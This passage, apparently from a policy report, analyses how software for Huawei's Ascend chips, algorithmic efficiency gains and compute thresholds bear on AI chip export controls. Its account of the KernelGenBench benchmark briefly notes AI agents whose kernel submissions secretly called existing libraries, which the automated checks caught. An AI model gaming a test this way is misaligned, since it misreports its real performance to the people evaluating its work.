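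In training, chips also have to combine their adjustments to the model's weights at every step. Leiphone describes the move from Nvidia's NCCL library to Huawei's HCCL as one of the main hurdles in training on Ascend. The two libraries differ in how programs call them, how fast they run and how they handle faults. An error in a single operation can ruin a run without any visible failure, and it may be noticed only after weeks of training on thousands of chips.

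### CUDA as a second barrier

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, with its own language, compiler, libraries and tools. The Daily Upside's *DeepSeek, Huawei Challenge the Software Powering Nvidia’s AI Dominance* dates CUDA to 2006 and lists rivals that failed to displace it, including ROCm from AMD, oneAPI from Intel, and OpenCL, which Apple, AMD and Qualcomm backed. Nvidia's libraries run only on Nvidia chips, and the fastest hand-written kernels use instructions that only those chips have. vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that many companies use to serve models, also tend to work on Nvidia chips first.

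Programming languages that work at a higher level than CUDA make AI models less dependent on particular chips. Triton, which OpenAI developed, leaves much of the chip-specific work to a compiler. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports on moving 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to MTIA, a chip that Meta designed for its own use. Eleven worked directly and were fast enough, while five needed rewriting, some of it minor. The engineers still expect to keep separate versions of complex kernels, because the best way to speed them up differs from chip to chip.

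Lock-in makes denial more effective at first. A Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia has to find other chips and rewrite its software for them, and until then it gets less out of each chip it owns. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move training code, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*. The article also reports a Huawei researcher's complaint that CANN made Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use.

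But software is a much weaker barrier than lithography. Once one company publishes a good kernel, every other company can copy it. CUDA makes export controls more effective at first, but the controls also give Chinese firms a reason to build a replacement for it, as they do with chipmaking tools.

Developers have to keep working to catch up, because new models need new kernels. Gao and colleagues write that new attention mechanisms, ways of routing tokens and number formats arrive faster than people can write Ascend kernels by hand. Nvidia's advantage is largely that it gets this work done first. Only Nvidia's software properly ran DeepSeek's previous generation of models, V3 and R1, on the day they were released, but Shan and colleagues found that both CUDA and CANN did so for V4.

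### Models fitted to the chips at hand

Hardware also influences which models people build. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best one. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the central methods by the 1980s, but the field grew quickly only when researchers began running them on graphics chips made for video games.

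Export controls similarly pushed DeepSeek towards a model that relies less on fast links between chips. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links because the export rule targeted link speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, describes how they adapted the model to the hardware. The links inside a server carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900, and the network between servers was slower still. The engineers therefore designed the model to send each token to experts in at most four servers, which limited traffic over the slowest connections.

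V4 continues this approach on Chinese hardware. Shan and colleagues describe it as designed partly for inference on Ascend. As a model writes, it stores data about all the earlier tokens, and V4 compresses these data about 50-fold for a text of a million tokens. This saves memory on any chip but is especially useful to a country short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). V4 also ran well on Nvidia chips from the first day, so designing for Ascend has not yet separated Chinese models from the rest of the field.

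### The September 2026 release for Ascend

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published programming tools that it had built with Huawei's help for Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to the announcement, each component corresponds to one DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips, and every TileLang kernel the company uses in training now has a fast version for Ascend.

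TileLang is a programming language for kernels. The programmer specifies how to divide the data into tiles and which level of memory each tile belongs in, and the compiler works out the transfers and the timing. According to Leiphone, a matrix-multiplication kernel takes about 30 lines in TileLang and more than 500 in CUDA. A chipmaker adds support for a new chip by writing a module that translates the general program into that chip's instructions, without changing the rest of the system. AMD's and Apple's chips already have official support, so this method works for hardware in ordinary computers as well as for Huawei's chips.

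A team at Peking University started the language, and its code became public in January 2025. An adapter for Ascend appeared that September. The 2026 release added native support for the Ascend 950. This support covers code generation, automatic scheduling and synchronisation, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*.

The two new libraries were DeepGEMM-Ascend, which multiplies matrices of 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers, and DeepEP-Ascend, which carries tokens between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model in both training and inference. Developers call both in nearly the same way as the Nvidia versions, so they can keep much of their existing code. The chipmaker Moore Threads has taken the same approach. Its *DeepGEMM Compatibility Wrapper (deep-gemm)* documents a package that lets programs written for DeepGEMM run on Moore Threads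 chips. DeepSeek also updated three existing components for Ascend: FlashMLA for attention, DeepSelect for picking out the most relevant data, and TileKernels for simpler operations.

Both new libraries require the Ascend 950, and DeepEP-Ascend also needs a particular type of link between chips. Neither library runs on the older 910C, which accounts for more than a quarter of Huawei's estimated production in 2026.

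DeepSeek reported 99.8 per cent of the chip's theoretical speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication on the 950DT under certain conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). This shows that using TileLang need not slow the chip down on a favourable task. But the published tests covered individual components, so they don't establish how fast a complete training run would be. They also ran on a hardware kit that DeepSeek does not distribute publicly, as TechRadar points out. In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program behind its own online service, with support for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* notes that the company had tested its speed only on Nvidia.

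Better evidence came on 1 December, when DeepSeek published its production inference code for Ascend together with data from live traffic. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives these figures for the model V4.1 Flash:

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed per request | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
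| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Observers believe the rival is a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Both chips earn the same price per token, so revenue measures useful output, and the Ascend delivers about 37 per cent as much. TecnoAndroid puts the Ascend's arithmetic speed at 17 per cent of the Nvidia GB200's and its memory bandwidth at 50 per cent. A result between those two figures is roughly what one would expect from the hardware, so poor software probably no longer explains much of the gap on this task.

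Software had explained much of it not long before. DeepSeek raised each 950DT's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second by improving its kernels and communication code and by spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. The traffic also suited the Ascend, which is weak at processing new input, at about a third of Blackwell's speed. On average, the system already held 97.2 per cent of the input from earlier requests and did not have to process it again.

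### AI systems that write kernels

AI models can now do part of the work of moving software to a different chip, and they do it better the more code for that chip they saw in training. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which describes a Huawei tool for writing kernels with AI, cites earlier tests in which models got at most 2.1 per cent of Ascend kernels right at the first attempt, compared with 44 to 53 per cent for CUDA. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) attributes the difficulty to unfamiliar hardware and programming languages, whereas models have learned CUDA from a lot of public code.

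Models get much better results when they can run their code, read the errors and try again. Gao and colleagues cite EvoKernel, a system that also stores what worked before and raised the share of correct kernels for Huawei-type chips from 11 to 83 per cent.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tested how well AI systems write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six types of hardware, one from Nvidia, one from each of three Chinese makers and two from anonymous makers. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test, and automatic checks caught submissions that secretly called an existing library. The table shows two of the systems, the coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 and the specialised agent AutoKernel with GLM-5.0. Speed is relative to the kernels already available on each platform, so 1 means equally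 fast.

| Hardware | Correct, Claude Code | Speed, Claude Code | Correct, AutoKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

Claude Code wrote correct kernels about as often on every chip, but AutoKernel did much worse on chips other than Nvidia's. Even Claude Code's kernels were slower than the existing ones on every chip, and on Platform A they ran at less than a fifth of the speed. Claude Code also used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on non-Nvidia chips as on Nvidia's, and took up to twice as long. But the whole study, which covered many systems, cost about $20,000 in model use, less than a kernel engineer earns in a year. Stronger models have come out since, so today's systems would probably do better.

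Speeding up single kernels does not guarantee a faster model. *FastKernels* (2026) tested five AI agents on 384 GPU tasks, then put the kernels back into their original models. Kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation made the whole model at most 1.25 times faster, and only 20 per cent of the winning sets ran correctly without changes. Agents are also starting to move complete training programs to other chips. *TrainBridge* (2026) uses them to adapt five programs from GPUs to Huawei's 910C, though on no more than eight devices, far fewer than are used to train leading models. AI has greatly reduced the routine work of leaving CUDA, but engineers still have to check the results and find the remaining speed gains.

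### Software or supply as the tighter limit

By the end of 2026, many analysts believed that production capacity had replaced software as the main limit on Chinese AI chips. UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* reports that Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan see capacity as the core constraint. A Deutsche Bank analyst thinks the debate has moved from whether Chinese chips can run leading models to whether they can do so economically at scale.

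Buyers' behaviour supports this view, since companies would be unlikely to queue for chips they could not use. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned in April that V4 would have limited throughput until Huawei shipped enough systems with the 950PR chip. In September Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet demand in China. DeepSeek has ordered at least 160,000 of the 950DT for about $2.56 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Leiphone. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output of the chip.

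There is much less evidence for training. Most of DeepSeek's order is for inference, and the company still trains mainly on Nvidia chips. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and *SLAI T-Rex* describes further training of the V4 models on an Ascend cluster. Neither amounts to training a leading model from scratch. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in September that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed, which suggests that success was not yet certain.

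Hardware is part of the difficulty. Training depends more on raw arithmetic than text generation does, and arithmetic is the 950DT's weakest area. But software may be holding it back too. The largest 950DT system Huawei had shown by July 2026 held 1,024 chips, although the design allows 8,192. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests two possible reasons for the slow uptake: a shortage of chips and a new architecture that forces developers to redesign their software.

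DeepSeek's success may also be hard for others to repeat, because it has unusually good kernel engineers and had close support from Huawei. A smaller company can download the December code, but UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that the release leaves out parts that a full online service needs, such as load balancing and a system for storing earlier input. Early interest was modest. When TechRadar checked, 515 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked DeepGEMM-Ascend, compared with 8,522 for the Nvidia version.

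Chip supply now probably limits inference by a company as capable as DeepSeek more than software does. Denying such companies inference capacity therefore depends mostly on the controls on chips, memory and lithography, and CUDA adds little. Software is still an additional barrier to training leading models. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training on its 950DT chip in 2027, when large runs will test Huawei's communication software much harder than DeepSeek's inference has.

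## Effective compute: how better software reduces the chips needed

Better kernels let a chip perform more operations per second. Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, and therefore fewer chips. The third premise of the case for chip controls is that the compute needed stays large. Whether it holds depends on how fast this saving grows. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found estimates from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A limit on chips could keep an ability out of reach for decades at the lowest rate, but would do so for only a year or two at the highest.

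### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Researchers express the saving through effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

The efficiency gain compares a newer way of training with an older one. If the new way needs a quarter of the FLOP to reach a given score, the gain is 4, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP using the new way counts as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old. Better algorithms and better data both count towards the gain, but faster kernels do not, because they shorten a run without changing how many operations it needs.

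Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates two quantities that are often both called "algorithmic progress". Frontier progress is what the developers with the most compute would gain from better software if their compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Forecasting how strong the best models will become requires the frontier rate, while a government that wants to know how long an existing capability will stay confined to large data centres needs the catch-up rate.

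Catching up is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure the frontier rate, researchers have to estimate how well an old method would have done with today's compute. Nobody ran that experiment at the time, so they train small models with the old method and extrapolate.

Catching up may be faster because, once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its outputs and know that the goal is reachable. But if extra compute adds little for the largest models, better software may matter more at the frontier than anywhere else.

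### Estimates of the yearly gain

The standard historical figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a reduction of just under 3× a year, or 22,000× over the period. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the figure was about 4× a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

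The 2024 method assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at what models can do instead of how well they predict text. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

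capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k shows how much extra compute helps and b stands for the quality of the software. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

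e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to software. Across the families, the estimates run from 1× to 50×. Following the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones raises the central figure to 9×. The estimates exclude models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, which makes sense for studying the frontier but leaves out one of the main ways to catch up.

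Scher included such models. For models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher selected every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the catch-up rate for that level.

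The rates differ widely between capability levels. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass 20 points, in March 2023. The compute needed to reach that level then fell by 8.6× a year until July 2025, or roughly 150-fold. At 45 points the rate was 30,000× a year, but it was measured over only seven months and started from Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. The median across all levels is 16× a year. The 60× in the title is a rounded mean, weighted by how much Scher trusted each level. Without the 45-point level, the mean would be about 25×.

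Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the benchmark study with Ho and colleagues, objected that Scher's result depended on two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a mean of 44× and the same median, and Shah withdrew the objection. Two other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so training compute no longer accounts for all the compute a capability requires.

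Two Alibaba models illustrate the problem with reasoning models. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. The new generation's base models, which had not gone through the later stages of training, performed about as well as the previous generation's.

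Shah still agreed that 3× a year was too low for catching up. Both predicted how much less compute a developer would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Scher's central guess was a 20-fold reduction and Shah's was about 13-fold, so they disagreed much less than the argument over 60× suggests.

Epoch AI's best guess covers all training compute, including the stages after pretraining, though Epoch warns that the number might change from day to day. In one of its supporting examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

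| Source | Subject | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best software | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Scher, from the data | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (mean) | 2× to 30,000× between levels |
| Scher, overall view | Catching up | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× |

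The last two ranges are 80 per cent intervals, so each has an estimated one-in-five chance of missing the true value. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Epoch AI staff produced most of them and Scher relied on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, which are often rough.

Prices provide a partial check. Scher cites work showing that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. These prices reflect the cost of running models rather than training them, but Scher takes them as mild evidence for a lower rate. For catching up, 10× a year seems a reasonable central figure, though the evidence doesn't rule out a rate several times higher or lower.

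### Better data or bigger runs

If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models do not differ enough in design to make that plausible, so Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from data. Developers once trained on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter text heavily, generate more of it with other models, and aim it at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

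Another possibility is that a few inventions account for most of the gain because they help more as training runs grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced modern components with older ones in a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Undoing four improvements made since 2017 raised the compute needed by only a third. Multiplying the separate effects of the four changes would have predicted a factor of 3.4, so multiplying published improvements together will overstate progress.

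The team then trained transformers of increasing size alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that was standard for language before transformers. For both, the prediction error above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 fell as a power of training compute C:

error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so transformers improve faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C:

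gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The measured advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the lines stay straight, the total gain over LSTMs passes 20,000× at around 10²³ FLOP.

Nearly all of that comes from two changes. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 846×, and a change in how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it accounts for almost 10×. An influential 2020 recipe had led developers to build models too big for their data, an error that wasted more compute at larger scales. All the other changes studied contribute only about 2.5× combined.

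Under this account, the rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. A modern transformer seems to become 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, simply because developers train it with more compute. A mixture-of-experts model is always about twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so that comparison shows no yearly progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been far smaller if the number of FLOP had not grown.

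However, the extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP is weak. The transformer runs went up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the 20,000× figure depends on extending the fitted lines by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small inaccuracies in slope have large effects. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the gain estimated for 2023 would be about 7 times lower or 11 times higher, even if the lines still matched the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the estimate ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×.

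The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs. The experiments did not cover better data or training after the predictive stage. Gundlach and colleagues probably have the direction right, because earlier work on speech also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but the size of the effect at the frontier is still almost unknown.

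Capabilities improved in the year before Epoch AI's review even though training compute grew little, so scale cannot explain all of the progress. Better data explains that improvement more easily than inventions that need ever larger training runs do.

### The acceleration of 2026

Most of these estimates stop in 2025, and progress has sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of the models it had trained since GPT-3.5 on a part of its own code that the models had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast.

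This is not an estimate of efficiency, because a lower loss can come from better software or from a bigger run. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the research. A comment on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*) similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of research and several delayed increases in compute arrived together. If so, the steep slope is a one-off and is weak evidence about 2027.

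Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after the predictive stage. Mowshowitz adds that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted the same gap, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

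Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a METR study reported in Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its researchers subjectively estimate that using AI to develop AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic withheld the breakdown between compute, data and algorithms, so outsiders cannot check it.

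If AI systems are now speeding up AI research, estimates of software progress from 2023 to 2025 could be too low for the years ahead. But a shortage of compute may slow that research again, because inventions that help only in large training runs still need those runs, however quickly an AI system thinks of them. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but the evidence for it weak.

### One training run, three years later

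The range of estimates matters a great deal in practice. Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took. With H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it needs

10²⁵ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200 chips.

If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of g each year, the run needs 3,200 / gᵗ chips after t years. The costs below use the rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed.

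| Yearly gain | Total gain after three years | Compute needed | H100s needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 for 90 days | $39 million |
| 3× | 27 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 120 for 90 days | $1.5 million |
| 10× | 1,000 | 10²² FLOP | 3 for 90 days | $39,000 |
| 60× | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 for about 32 hours | $180 |

If software efficiency improves 3× a year, the run still takes a small data centre, but at 10× it fits in a single server. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval covers almost the entire table, from about 400 chips at 2× a year to one chip for a little over two days at 50×.

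The same formula gives ln(3,200) / ln(g) years until one H100 can do the job in 90 days. That is a little over seven years at 3× a year, three and a half at 10×, and two at 60×.

The 60× row is hard to believe as a forecast. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 600 million weights on 13 billion tokens. A model that small could hardly store the knowledge in a model like GPT-4. Scher's lines also cover less than two and a half years each, and the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by only 8.6× a year. The 10× row is more plausible, since 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model of about 9 billion weights.

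These figures cover only the final training run. A newcomer also has to obtain good data, hire people who know the methods, and pay for failed experiments. These requirements slow a small group more than a state.

### Large holders of chips stay ahead

Better software helps actors with many chips as well as those with few. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, in which every actor can train a better model with the compute it already has. Actors with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

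The formula that Ho and colleagues used shows how this works. If two developers have equally good software and one has R times as much compute, the gap in capability is k × ln(R). Better software raises both developers and leaves the gap unchanged. But the time it takes the smaller developer to reach the larger one's present level gets shorter:

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Nvidia's new computing power at about 26 times Huawei's. If two blocs' training runs differed by that factor, the smaller bloc would be three years behind if software efficiency improved 3× a year, 17 months behind at 10×, and about ten months behind at 60×. Export controls can therefore preserve a lead even while software improves quickly, though faster improvement shortens the lead.

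The assumption of equal software could be wrong in either direction. The leader may keep its best methods secret or use stronger models to find better ones, which would widen its lead. The follower can learn from published research and from the leader's models, which would narrow it. A lead also matters less for tasks with a ceiling, because once a model can do everything a particular attack requires, a rival gains little from having one that is twice as good.

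This reply to the efficiency argument therefore supports denial, but it gives much less support to efforts to stop a given dangerous capability from spreading. Epoch AI's example is a model that can help novices make biological weapons. If efficiency gains spread easily, those novices could have enough compute to train such a model themselves soon after the leading companies first built one. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this and want the largest developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before those capabilities become widely available.

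Whether there is enough time to prepare depends on how quickly better software reduces the chips needed and on what the defence requires. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold each year, a single H100 would be enough for the run in the example after three and a half years. That may be ample time to repair software that a model can attack, but too little for biological threats, where a defence could require new vaccines and stockpiles.

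### Gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues infer from their results that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. If the best new methods help only in very large training runs, a dangerous capability could remain out of small actors' reach for longer than the headline rates of algorithmic progress imply.

The scales in the experiments weaken this argument. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 10¹⁵ FLOP in about two and a half seconds. In 90 days it performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at that scale the fitted lines already give transformers an advantage of roughly 2,000× over LSTMs. Anyone with a single modern AI chip can therefore get most of the gains that the paper calls scale-dependent. Scale dependence would limit small actors only if the gains from future inventions began at much larger scales, perhaps above 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody knows whether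 they will.

Nearly all the models in Scher's data are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot explain why the compute needed for a given score fell so fast between 2023 and 2025. Better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and reasoning are more likely causes, and these helped small models a great deal.

Software gains that grow with scale strengthen the case that a lead can last. With the fitted exponents, a tenfold advantage in chips helps developers using transformers as much as a 24-fold advantage would have helped developers using LSTMs. If future methods have the same property, withholding chips from a rival will also deny it part of the benefit of better software.

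Methods that work best at large scales would also help an agreement between rivals, because a ceiling on the size of training runs would keep everyone below those scales. The ceiling would then slow some of the progress that erodes it. It would not slow improvements that work in runs below the ceiling, such as better data. If those improvements alone raised effective compute 10× a year, the states would have to cut the permitted compute by 90% every year to hold capability constant, unless they also slowed the research itself, as Barnett proposes.

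## Compute thresholds and what they miss

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of chip cluster, above which a rule applies. The fourth premise of the case for chip controls is that compute is a reasonable guide to danger. Better software makes any fixed threshold less effective each year. But thresholds would have gaps even if software stopped improving, because a model can become more capable, or pass to a new owner, without another large training run.

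### Filters, duties to report and bans

The mildest use of a compute threshold is to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. A threshold can also trigger a duty to report, which requires the developer to tell a government about a large training run and the safety measures around it, or a ban on runs above the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using thresholds as a filter and for reporting, but they think compute is too crude a measure to determine by itself which safety measures a developer must take.

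The European Union's AI Act uses its compute threshold mainly as a filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission may also change the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act has no automatic formula for doing so. He cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

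California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Developers that release a model above the threshold must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A 2023 executive order had required developers to report training runs of that size to the federal government, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

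### The lines in four proposed agreements

Proposed international agreements use compute thresholds to set bans. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from four 2025 proposals: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that Barnett's regime follows, the "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts limits on cluster speed into equivalent numbers of H100 chips.

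| Proposal | Training runs: ban above | Training runs: licence or monitoring above | Clusters: ban above | Clusters: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
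| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest proposal would forbid a run a tenth of that size, while the loosest two would allow a run fifty times as large as GPT-4's. The proposals reflect different views of how close the danger is, and no measurement yet settles that question.

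Limits on cluster size reinforce limits on FLOP, because a cluster can perform only a limited number of operations in a given time. At 40 per cent utilisation, the largest cluster that Aguirre would allow would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest under *A Narrow Path* would take about eight years. A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring under the Scher draft would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who knows only how many chips a site holds can therefore calculate an upper limit on the compute it has used for training. That makes cluster size easier for a foreign government to check than a FLOP total, which depends on what the chips were doing.

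### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure by comparing it with others a regulator could use. Training compute is a single number, which a developer can calculate from the model's design and the amount of data. A large run ties up tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to plan it in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for the figure before training starts and require, for instance, better protection against theft during the run.

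The amount of compute used in training is also hard to dispute. A cloud provider can confirm it from records of chip use without seeing the data or the weights, whereas experts can disagree at length over which test best measures a skill. Developers can't easily reduce it to escape a rule, because with the same training method, less compute produces a weaker model. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million.

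Training compute is only a rough proxy for the harm a model could do. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring new capabilities, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but each of these relationships is loose. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

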